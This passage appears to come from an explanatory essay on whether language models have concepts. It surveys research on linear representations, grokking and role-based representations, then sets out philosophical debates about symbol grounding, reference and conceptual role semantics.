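The law is exact only for a linear network that has one hidden layer and only multiplies and adds. Yang and colleagues also assume that its output weights are always at their best values, that the data have a convenient symmetry, and that training minimises squared error instead of the loss language models use. Adding a nonlinear step such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can change the result. In a balanced version of the problem with noiseless targets, a ReLU network reaches α = 1 only if the inputs contain at least as much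 signal as noise. With extremely noisy inputs, α approaches −1.

Two other predictions are more useful for thinking about real networks. If the targets have a higher score than the inputs, adding layers brings the final score closer to the targets' score. In the example above, six hidden layers instead of one would raise α from 0.82 to 0.90. The score can also rise above its final value during training, because the shape pattern grows before the interaction does. When the initial weights are very small, α stays close to 1 for so long that training may well stop before it falls.

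Yang and colleagues confirmed the effects of depth and initial weights in small image-recognition networks. They also tested Google's Gemma 4 E2B on 18 translation attributes, such as English to Spanish. Removing the nonlinear step just before the measured vectors raised α for all 18. This supports their separate finding that such steps weaken shared directions, but it doesn't test the law for the end of training. The law's main lesson for language models is probably that noisy targets need not prevent shared directions. The next word is a noisy target because many continuations are usually possible, but a strong enough signal in the text can make up for the noise.

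### Hidden variables and how often words meet

Theories of next-token prediction describe what the vectors contain in more detail. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, assume that hidden variables such as tense, topic and sentiment generate both the text so far and the next token. They prove that, under certain conditions, the last layer's vector is approximately

*f*(*x*) ≈ **A** [log *P*(*z*₁ | *x*), …, log *P*(*z*ₗ | *x*)] + **b**

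The brackets hold the log-probability of every value of every hidden variable, given the text. The fixed matrix **A** combines these numbers linearly. If a text makes the past tense 99% probable, the entries are −0.01 for past and −4.61 for present. Rewriting the text so that the present tense is 99% probable swaps the two entries. Because **A** is fixed and linear, this swap shifts *f* in the same way in a recipe as in a court judgment, provided the other variables' probabilities stay the same.

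The proof assumes that the output vectors differ in enough directions, as in the argument about "king" and "queen". It also assumes that the text almost completely determines the hidden variables, and that different next tokens imply only slightly different distributions over them. Liu and colleagues call these conditions mild, but the second is doubtful near the start of a text, since the single word "The" leaves nearly every variable open.

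The researchers tested the theory by training a second network to undo the mixing, then comparing the numbers it recovered with estimates from supervised probes for 27 attributes. Across several text-only models, the best version reached correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned list, reached about 0.60 to 0.70. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, the new method often did better, but not by a statistically significant margin.

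A model may not learn every attribute equally well. Wang (2026) proves in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* that accurate prediction places tokens close together if they occur in similar contexts, but the proof allows 10 times as much error for a token that is 100 times rarer.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found a similar dependence for facts. They studied relations such as that between a country and its capital, or a musician and an instrument. For each relation they looked for one linear map, *W***s** + **b**, from the vector **s** for the subject ("Miles Davis") to the vector from which the model predicts the answer ("trumpet"). A shared direction is the special case where *W* leaves **s** unchanged and **b** is the direction.

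They fitted each map to eight examples and used it to edit the subject's vector, for instance to make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. They judged the maps mainly by the share of edits that worked. They then counted how often subjects and answers appeared together in the training data, which for the OLMo models meant searching about 2 trillion tokens.

The success of the edits correlated more strongly with how often the subject and answer appeared together (0.82) than with the overall frequency of the subject (0.66) or the answer (0.59). Over 90% of edits made with the maps worked once a relation's average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's training data, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B's. It made little difference whether a relation passed the threshold early or late in training. Merullo and colleagues didn't retrain a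 model on text with altered frequencies, so common relations may also be easier for other reasons.

A model can know facts without having such a linear map, so the absence of one isn't evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but only 44% of edits worked for that relation. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. How the model retrieves these answers is still unknown.

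### Similarity that appears early and fades

Co-occurrence can explain why two contexts get similar vectors if the same words follow both. But long passages almost never repeat, so the training data usually contains only one continuation of a given context. If training on such data continues until the loss reaches zero, a theory called neural collapse predicts that all inputs with the same answer get the same vector and that the vectors for different answers end up equally far apart. For example, if each combination of color and shape were a separate answer, the vector for red circles would be no closer to the vector for red squares than to the one for blue squares.

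Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on artificial languages to see whether this happens. In the simplest language, each input consists of an identification number, a shade and a kind of shape, such as "768 dark_red small_circle", and the right answer is the single token "red_circle". Two colours and four shapes give eight possible answers. Nothing in the loss makes "red_circle" more similar to "red_square" than to "blue_star".

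By the 30th pass through the 800 examples, the vectors nonetheless reflected how many attributes the inputs shared. For some models, the correlation with the ideal pattern was close to 1. By the 10,000th pass, much of this structure had faded and the vectors had moved towards being equally far apart. The fully collapsed state has an abstraction score of 0 in Yang and colleagues' terms, because the step from red circle to red square is at right angles to the step from blue circle to blue square.

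Both the early similarity and the later collapse were stronger in larger models, so a lack of capacity didn't cause the similarity. It also appeared in a language where the classes of the subject and verb determined the class of the object, and in one where the relevant word depended on nested brackets. In the bracketed language, the narrowest models kept more of the similarity to the end of training.

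Zhao and colleagues studied a simplified model that just adds up word vectors and scales the sum to length 1. They proved that the first step of training tends towards the shared attributes, while the best possible solution is the collapsed one. The early similarity must come from the inputs, since it is absent from the answers. Current language models may never reach the later phase, because they see most of their training text only once and short contexts repeat with different continuations. Zhao and colleagues leave that question open.

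### Grokking, or the late switch to a rule

Training can also move in the opposite direction, from isolated answers to a general rule. In the standard example, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information that 5 comes after 4.

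Addition modulo 97 has 97², or 9,409, possible questions. A network can get its training questions right by storing a table of answers, but the table doesn't help with any other question. In the most dramatic run, a network trained on half of the equations for division modulo 97 got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. On the remaining equations, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000 and reached near-perfect accuracy only around step 1,000,000. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that a researcher discovered this delayed improvement after forgetting to stop a run before going on holiday.

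Addition has a compact rule that suits a network. Put each number *a* at the angle θₐ = 360° × *a*/97 on a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn takes care of the wrapping. The network can do this with products of sines and cosines:

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

Power and colleagues found circular arrangements in some of the trained networks. Neel Nanda and colleagues later identified circuits that use sines and cosines. According to *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), these circuits began to form before accuracy on new questions improved, so the change inside the network was more gradual than the test scores suggested. The networks use these circular arrangements to work out their answers, unlike the circle of months in a word embedding.

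Training may replace a table that already gives perfect answers because, with enough training examples, the rule achieves a low loss with smaller parameters. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) attributes this explanation to Varma and colleagues. Many training methods include weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters and so favours the rule. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most other changes they tried. It isn't strictly necessary, since they ran the million-step experiment without it.

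The account also predicts when there will be no delay. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), all 20 networks trained on modular multiplication switched late, but on sparse parity, where the theory predicts no such gap in parameter size, accuracy on new questions rose together with training accuracy. A rule doesn't always emerge. Power and colleagues' networks never generalised on *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of the table.

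### Words and their roles

To represent a sentence, a model needs more than a direction for each word. If it only added the vectors for the words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same result. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks solve this by combining each word with a role, such as subject or object. In the scheme they tested, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, the word and the role each have a vector, and the combination is a table made by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other.

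Suppose "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). With cats as the subject and dogs as the object, the summed table has columns (2, 1) and (1, 3). Swapping the animals swaps the columns, but adding the word vectors alone gives (3, 4) either way.

Their method, DISCOVER, finds the word and role vectors, plus one linear transformation, that best reproduce a network's own vectors. The researchers then replace the originals with these reconstructions and check whether the network still gives the right output. They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. With roles that give a letter's position from both ends, average accuracy was 97.3% in the worst combination of network and task, and above 99% in all the others.

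They then analysed seven large language models, six trained only on text and one, Gemma 3 27B, also trained on images. The vectors for full stops contained much of the preceding sentence or list, and role-based reconstructions captured this content well. But for complex sentences, roles based on word order worked better than roles based on grammar.

The most extensive tests used GPT-OSS-20b, a text-only model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. The researchers replaced the model's vectors for the variable parts of the input at every layer. Accuracy fell most in arithmetic, by 2.36 percentage points. They also edited individual parts. For example, in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it back as a description of the subject. The model then usually responded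 as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

A network could pass these tests with a separate, unrelated vector for every pairing, such as "cats as subject". To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairings when fitting DISCOVER, for example every list with C in third place. If the pairings were unrelated, DISCOVER could only guess where the leftover letters belonged, and with three letters it would be right one time in six. It did far better than that in nearly all of the small networks, and also beat guessing on the full stops in the large models. This is good evidence that the networks combine words and roles systematically, which is relevant to the requirement that concepts be freely recombinable. But the researchers chose the candidate roles, and a reconstruction may succeed using finer roles than the network does. DISCOVER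 also doesn't explain how the network builds these vectors.

### Data, objective and design

The data determine which structure is useful to learn. When McCoy and colleagues trained the same kinds of small network to put letters in alphabetical order, a task in which the original positions don't matter, they could reconstruct the networks' representations well without using positions. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) observe in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that networks typically learn from data that symbolic systems produced. Words in sentences and programs already have roles, so a network that represents words by their roles may have learned that structure from its training text.

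The training objective rewards a model for representing a distinction if it improves predictions, but it doesn't determine the geometry of the representation. Stretching all the context vectors along one axis and shrinking the output vectors to match leaves every probability unchanged, as Wang's analysis allows. Parallel directions stay parallel, but a cosine of 0.82 could become 0.6 or 0.95. The objective also doesn't favor a general rule over a lookup table, or the reverse, when both give the right answers on the training data.

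The network's design and the training settings help determine which of these solutions a network learns. In Zhao and colleagues' simplified model, leaving out the step that scales vectors to length 1 is enough to make the similarity between red circles and red squares permanent. For grokking, the settings seem to matter more than the kind of network. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports the same delay in linear regression and other methods that don't use a neural network. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) linked the delay to the size of the weights, and could produce it on images and language and remove it from arithmetic. Design can still affect how quickly a network learns the rule. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) describes work by Yıldırım in which keeping a network's vectors on a sphere made it learn the rule for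 cyclic arithmetic sooner.

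## The view that concepts require contact with the world

A text-only model places "January" on the circle of months using only the word's relations to other words. Sceptics argue that the model therefore lacks the concept, because a concept has to be about something, and relations between words never connect a word to a thing.

### The dictionary and the octopus

The psychologist Stevan Harnad named this problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), where he imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, never to their meanings. Harnad thought the task difficult but possible for someone who already speaks another language, since codebreakers do something similar using their first language and their knowledge of the world. He thought it impossible for someone with no language. A footnote adds that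 the whole of Chinese literature would be no better than a dictionary, which makes the learner's situation close to that of a modern language model.

His solution was that some words get their meaning through the senses. A child learns to recognise horses and stripes by sight. If someone then tells her that a zebra is a horse with stripes, she can identify the first zebra she sees. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how many words a reader must already know in a way like this. If a dictionary defines "big" as "not small" and "small" as "not big", the reader must have learned at least one of them elsewhere. Most words therefore don't need direct contact with the world as long as some have it, but none have it in a text-only model.

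As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, Harnad directed this argument at symbolic AI (programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules), not at neural networks, whereas the philosopher John Searle directed his similar "Chinese Room" argument at both. Harnad even proposed neural networks as the part of the mind that links names to sensory input. But a text-only model can't do that job, because it has no sensory input. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies Harnad's argument to text in general.

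In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make the case against language models in particular. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it.

In Bender and Koller's best-known example, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say to similar messages.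 Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say that the octopus would now fail, because a useful answer requires connecting the words to real things, and that its earlier replies made sense only because A interpreted them.

The prediction about the bear has not held up well. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the question in 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!", but current text-only models give sensible advice. The experiments on grokking show that networks can learn general rules instead of memorising answers. This weakens Bender and Koller's argument that a system without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies because people always have new things to say. But the octopus still couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, however many messages it had read.

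Bender and Koller also imagine a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub but has never seen what any program does with an input. It would be absurd to expect this model to run a program. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that these tests provide some grounding, but say that a developer would have to equip the model to recognise and interpret them. The need for this seems doubtful, since language models learn to use many kinds of text without such help.

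They limit their argument to systems that learn only by predicting strings. They say a model could conceivably learn some meaning from text with photographs, or from data that state how two pieces of text are related, such as whether one follows from the other. The argument therefore applies most clearly to base models, and less clearly to models that developers have trained further with examples and ratings.

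### Statistics as the better explanation

If models don't grasp meaning, something else must explain why they do so well. Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, offers an explanation that doesn't rely on claims about bodies or senses. Titus proposes that a system understands only if the meanings of its internal states help to causally explain what it does, a condition called the Functioning Criterion.

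Titus's Statistical Hypothesis is that language models don't meet this requirement. People choose words for their meanings, so where words appear in text correlates strongly with what they mean. A system that tracks only where words appear will therefore produce text that makes sense. Similarly, a machine that picks red apples in an orchard where the red apples are the ripe ones will deliver ripe fruit, but colour rather than ripeness explains which apples it picks.

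The mathematics of word embeddings partly supports this, because the derivation of the circle of months does not use the fact that January is cold in Europe. But a network might predict text better by tracking the season than by tracking each pair of words separately. Titus takes this possibility seriously and calls it the most interesting reply.

Researchers can use causal abstraction analysis, which relies on interventions, to test an explanation stated in terms of meanings. Titus considers the method promising, but not the evidence from one study that applied it to BERT. More recent experiments go further. McCoy and colleagues intervened on GPT-OSS-20b so that it treated the economists in a sentence as polite, which shows that the model uses information about who is polite in the sentence. A sceptic can still reply that this is sensitivity to sentence structure, and that nothing in the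 experiment involves actual politeness.

Titus extends the argument to systems that learn from captioned images, because they too learn which items tend to go together. Bender and Koller are less strict, since they expect photographs to help.

### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach a more radical conclusion from two premises:

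- A model's outputs can have literal meanings only if the model has certain kinds of intentions.
- Language models cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their defence of the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false, even though her listeners would naturally take her words in the sense that makes them true. Her intention must therefore have helped determine what she said.

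The argument then extends to all words. Letters and sounds mean nothing by themselves, and different communities attach different meanings to them. In Britain "boot" can mean the storage space of a car, while in Canada it means footwear. A speaker has to adopt one set of conventions, though she need not think about it. Sita has one concept for the bat that is a mammal and another for the bat used in sports, and her intention to mean the mammal consists in that concept having led her to speak.

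Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by arguing that a model's inputs lose the information that matters. Tokenizers split text for efficiency, without regard to units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same vector in either sense. The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, and it has no means of identifying its data as language. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers what she believes about the F train. They say a model has no memories of either place and only predicts tokens.

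Some of these claims are wrong, or at least too strong. Most English tokens are whole words, and "bat" has the same vector in every context only until the model's layers begin to revise it. Llama-2's vectors contain a little information about where places in New York City are. If an intention is an internal state that leads to speech, a model with separate states for the two kinds of bat would have at least part of what Sita has.

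Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument. Any set of vectors is open to many interpretations, so the fact that a model has two separate states doesn't make either of them about an animal. But the same is true of patterns of activity in a brain. To use this argument against models, one needs an account of what makes Sita's concept about bats, and that account has to exclude the model.

An internalist theory of meaning might seem to remove the need for contact with the world, because it locates meaning in the mind and not in links to outside things. On one such theory, a word's meaning is its conceptual role, the part it plays in reasoning. In the easiest case, people who mean "and" by a word infer "A and B" from A together with B, and infer A from "A and B". A model's outputs may well fit this pattern.

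Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that an electrical circuit can conform to it too, if current flows only when two switches are both on. The pattern amounts to the concept AND only if A and B are claims that can be true or false. Since they have already argued that a model's outputs make no claims, they conclude that its "and" is meaningless as well. The response therefore depends on their main argument, and won't persuade anyone who rejects that. (Whether conceptual roles are enough for words like "red" is a question for the next view.)

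They also explain why the outputs seem meaningful. Readers give them an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and the reply mentions bats, the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal because this makes the reply relevant and informative. People can learn true things this way even if, strictly speaking, the chatbot has said nothing.

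### Referring to someone you have never met

The main reply to the sceptics is that people constantly refer to things they have had no contact with. In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word's reference depends largely on its history. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and others pick it up from them. Centuries later, someone at the end of this chain can use the name to refer to that person without knowing anything accurate about them.

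Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate this with a student called Luke. He knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from one sentence, according to which Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. The message is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. If "Peano" in the message referred to whoever fits Luke's beliefs, it would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. The message is instead about Peano, and only the history of the name connects Luke to him.

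Putnam gave similar examples for ordinary nouns. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is still false, because the speaker defers to people who know about trees. Putnam also imagined a Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets believed the same things about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

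Mandelkern and Linzen apply this view to models. If ants happen to trace Luke's sentence in the sand, their trail isn't about Peano, because no chain connects it to him. Sceptics say a model is in the same position because it receives only strings of symbols, but people have long used those strings to refer. A word's history fixes what it refers to even if the speaker has no access to that history. Whether a model's "Peano" refers to Peano therefore depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of the name goes back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen see some evidence that it does, since current models converse in ordinary ways, but they leave the question open.

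They end with the example of Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, connected to the world only by a text screen. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and to write about Peano. Most people would presumably accept that he is referring to Peano. This is a strong argument that reference doesn't require sensory contact. The example is less informative about language models, because Izzy is a human being who presumably wants to get out.

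### Whether borrowing a name takes an intention

Kripke required more than a chain of speakers passing on a name. Someone who picks up the name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If Kripke hears of Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark, he has begun a new use and is not referring to the emperor.

Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the intention needed to refer can be very slight. Children refer successfully without being able to say anything coherent about reference, so an implicit tendency to use words as one's community does should be enough. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to know whether models have even that tendency. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that they do, and add that a general intention to go along with the community wouldn't settle which kind of bat a speaker means.

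Millière and Buckner describe two bolder answers. Koch argues that a model's design can replace the speaker's intention, which was supposed to ensure that people keep using a name for the same thing. A system that reproduces the patterns in human text ensures this without any mental states. Pepp drops the requirement of an intention altogether. People sometimes refer to things involuntarily, and children refer to things with little understanding, so mechanical repetition may be enough to borrow a name's reference.

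Names with many bearers pose a difficulty for these answers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise it against a related theory by Cappelen and Dever, on which a name refers to the main source of the information the system has stored under it. If most of a model's information under "Muhammad" comes from texts about the boxer Muhammad Ali, the model would refer to Ali even while telling a different Muhammad his credit score. A defender can reply that the conversation selects the right chain, much as it does between people. But the defender then has to explain how context does this without an intention, and a general appeal to repetition or design doesn't explain it.

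### Names that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine how far a model's words can inherit their reference from human writing. On the view they call bibliotechnism, a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a photocopier, with no beliefs, desires or intentions. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. If the page is photocopied by accident, the word on the copy also refers to him, but only derivatively, because the original does.

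Lederman and Mahowald show that the new sentences models write can also inherit meaning. A program might replace every name in a sentence with a random name from its data, turning "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, so it must mean something, even if no one has thought it before. The name comes from one source and the grammatical structure from another, and the program reliably preserves both. A program that picked every word at random could produce a sensible sentence only by accident. Each word would still refer, but Lederman and Mahowald judge that the whole sentence would mean nothing.

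This explanation fails when a model makes up a name for something new. Suppose a model draws a castle with keyboard characters and names its left tower Brindlemoor. No one has used the name for that tower before, so the model has no earlier reference to inherit. Yet it can go on to describe Brindlemoor, apparently referring to the tower each time it uses the name.

Lederman and Mahowald think that bibliotechnism can handle such cases only by becoming so complicated that it loses much of its appeal. It would be simpler to say that the model intended to name the tower. According to interpretationism, a theory associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Anyone who thinks this theory might be true should therefore count new names as some evidence that models have intentions. Pepp instead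 suggests a more basic ability to have a particular object in mind, which doesn't depend on beliefs or language.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's idea of ersatz meaning suggests another response. A user who asks the model to put a flag on Brindlemoor intends to refer to the tower, so the name may get its reference from the user. This seems possible, but it implies that "Brindlemoor" referred to nothing until someone read it.

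### Reference without a concept

Even if a model's words inherit their reference from earlier human uses, this doesn't show that the model has the corresponding concepts. The photocopier's "Shakespeare" refers to the poet, but the photocopier has no concept of Shakespeare. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer and set aside whether the model itself does. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) likewise treats inheritance as explaining how a model's words may be connected to earlier human uses. Pepp's answer to Kripke strengthens the point, because if mechanical repetition is enough to pass on a reference, we learn almost nothing about a system from the fact that it does so.

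Unlike a photocopier, a person who can't tell elms from beeches knows that elms are trees, can infer that they have roots, and can wonder whether the one outside will survive the winter. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some such inferences may be necessary for a speaker to refer at all. They also note that a language model should be able to learn such connections between words.

Given this reply, a model's lack of contact with elms doesn't by itself prevent its word "elm" from being about them, if the model can reason about elms as well as this person can. But the model may still lack the concept, since the word would refer to elms even if the model could only copy it.

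### What evidence the sceptics would accept

Harnad proposed a behavioural test of whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. If it could do this as well as people do, he would accept that its symbols have meanings of their own, though this would not prove that it has subjective experience. Bender and Koller suggest similar tests, such as asking a model how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. A text-only model can't take these tests without a camera or some other source of images, and training it to use one would provide the contact with the world that it lacked. Researchers can still test how much it has learned about the senses from text.

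Bender and Koller also discuss a test that involves only text. Some systems learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without examples of translations. If these systems became as accurate as those that learn from such examples, Bender and Koller write, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they add that accurate translation might not require understanding. With that reply available, it is hard to see how any success with text alone could count against their conclusion.

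Titus's argument is the easiest to test by experiment. It would fail if interventions showed that explanations in terms of meaning predict a model's behaviour better than explanations in terms of word statistics, especially in cases where the two predict different outputs. Experiments also bear on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's factual claims, such as the one about the vector for "bat".

However, Hattiangadi and Schoubye also make an argument that no experiment on a model could settle. They imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and whose texts have exactly the same statistics as ours. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English texts. They conclude that models are sensitive to the statistics of texts and not to what the texts mean.

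Since the two models are identical, no probe or intervention could distinguish them. But the example closely resembles Twin Earth, where people with the same beliefs use "water" to refer to different liquids, and nobody concludes that the word is meaningless. A follower of Kripke and Putnam can say that one model inherits the meanings of English and the other those of English*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that people inherit meanings only because they have the right intentions. Whether inheritance requires intentions is a question about what meaning is, and the answer would not change any measurement of the models.

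## The view that a concept is its relations to other concepts

Someone who can't recognise an elm may still be able to reason about elms. According to conceptual role semantics, a concept gets its content from the connections to other concepts that make such reasoning possible. The role of ELM in a person's thinking includes what she can infer from something's being an elm and what would lead her to conclude that it is one. People's writing expresses many of these connections, so a model trained only on text might learn them.

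Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that language models have already learned some of the relations between concepts. In response to Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment, they point out that many words, such as "justice", are meaningful without standing for an object anyone can point to. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such instrument exists, and they can reason that a King of San Francisco would live in the Presidio.

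Piantadosi and Hill think the same is true of many concrete nouns. A country could make its postage stamps out of glass, make them too small to see, or replace physical stamps with ones tracked online. These would still be stamps, because a stamp is roughly something people pay for and attach to a letter to get it delivered. The concept therefore depends on PAYMENT, LETTER and DELIVERY. When credit cards became a new form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

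### What the role of "prime number" consists of

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists "prime number", along with "justice" and "quark", among the concepts that perception does not directly ground. Its role is unusually easy to write down. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that only 1 and the number itself divide exactly. Someone who has the concept can make inferences such as these:

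- 91 is 7 × 13, so 91 is not prime.
- This number is prime and greater than 2, so it is odd.
- None of 2, 3, 5 and 7 divides 97, and 11 × 11 is already more than 97, so 97 is prime.
- 7 is prime and divides *a* × *b*, so it divides *a* or *b*. (The number 6 isn't prime, and it divides 4 × 9 without dividing either 4 or 9.)

These inferences connect PRIME to DIVIDE, MULTIPLY and ODD, which have connections of their own. None of the inferences depends on what anything looks or feels like. A child who can recite "2, 3, 5, 7, 11" but can't make any of these inferences doesn't yet have the concept PRIME, while someone who makes all of them but calls primes "blips" does.

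The connections must also affect what the thinker infers. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986), the philosopher Ned Block gives the example of an internal sentence that links "Felix is a cat" to "Felix is an animal". It means "if Felix is a cat, Felix is an animal" only if it tends to produce "Felix is an animal" when combined with "Felix is a cat", and "Felix is not a cat" when combined with "Felix is not an animal".

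Textbooks and online forums contain countless written inferences about primes. Piantadosi and Hill have a more general argument for concepts that people rarely spell out. People's concepts shape what they write, so a learner can work backwards from the writing to the concepts, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the Moon. They also cite a result from physics, in which Packard and colleagues reconstructed the geometry of a multidimensional system from a record of only one dimension. This makes it plausible that text preserves some of the structure of thought, but it can't show how much, which Piantadosi and Hill accept is an empirical question. In their view, researchers can determine which meanings a model has only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not by looking at its design or training data.

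### If every connection counts

Holism is the view that all of a concept's connections to other concepts are part of it. The eighteenth-century mathematician Christian Goldbach counted 1 as a prime, which gives 6 several prime factorisations, including 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3. Mathematicians today don't count 1 as a prime, so 6 has only one. If holism is right, Goldbach's PRIME was a different concept from ours. His FACTOR must then have been different too, because it is connected to PRIME, and so on through the rest of arithmetic. Since no two people agree about everything, no two people would share any concept, and it would be hard to explain how they understand each other.

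One response is to count only a few of the connections. Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* gives the example of "chase", which might then simply mean "try to catch". This is harder with "cat". Block pointed out in 1986 that if only defining inferences count, such as the one from "cat" to "animal", then "cat" has the same role as "dog". The inference from "cat" to "probably able to purr" would separate them, but it isn't part of a definition.

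Block proposes replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity. On this view, Goldbach and a modern mathematician can understand each other because their concepts are very similar. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore object that any two things are similar in some respect, so the proposal explains nothing until someone says which respect matters.

Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, use word vectors to answer the objection that, if a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words, any small change alters every meaning. They propose comparing words' distances from each other and ignoring their coordinates, since rotating all the vectors changes the coordinates but not the distances. Spaces with different numbers of dimensions can also be compared, by checking whether a word has the same nearest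 neighbours in each. In vectors they computed from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, the neighbours of "know" include "understand", "see" and "think". They then added more text to the data for this model, and did the same for a larger model built from Wikipedia and a philosophy encyclopedia. The relations between words changed, but less for words that already appeared often and in consistent ways. So a small change in the text does not greatly change every word's relations.

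Language models complicate this view because they give a word a different vector in every context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied 23 base models, most of them text-only. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and into prompts that asked for something specific, such as the word's sensory properties or a typical situation. Changing the prompt moved each word's vector in a different direction and by a different amount, but words that moved in similar ways in one model tended to do so in others. Hu and colleagues could use the pattern in one model to predict, better than chance, how other words would move in a second model. This suggests that relations between concepts can be fairly stable even when the vectors change.

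If similarity is enough, whether a model has the concept PRIME becomes a question of degree. It depends on how closely the model's network of connections matches a person's, and the theory doesn't specify how close the match must be.

### Perception and action

Conceptual role semantics originally covered more than links between concepts. In *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (1997), Block defines a concept's role as its part in perception, thought and decision-making. For example, people apply the concept RED when they see a tomato, and they brake when they apply it to a traffic light. Both connections are part of the concept's role, and a text-only model has neither. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly argues that even theories based on inference require some interaction with the world.

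Piantadosi and Hill respond that reference is just one aspect of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others. A model that lacks it may still have the rest. They give the example of "water", which already had a meaning before chemists discovered H₂O. The discovery added a connection to a concept people already had. They also accept that perception and action like ours may lead to the richest understanding. Their reply works well for PRIME, which loses almost nothing without the senses, but is less convincing for RED, which loses the part most people would mention first.

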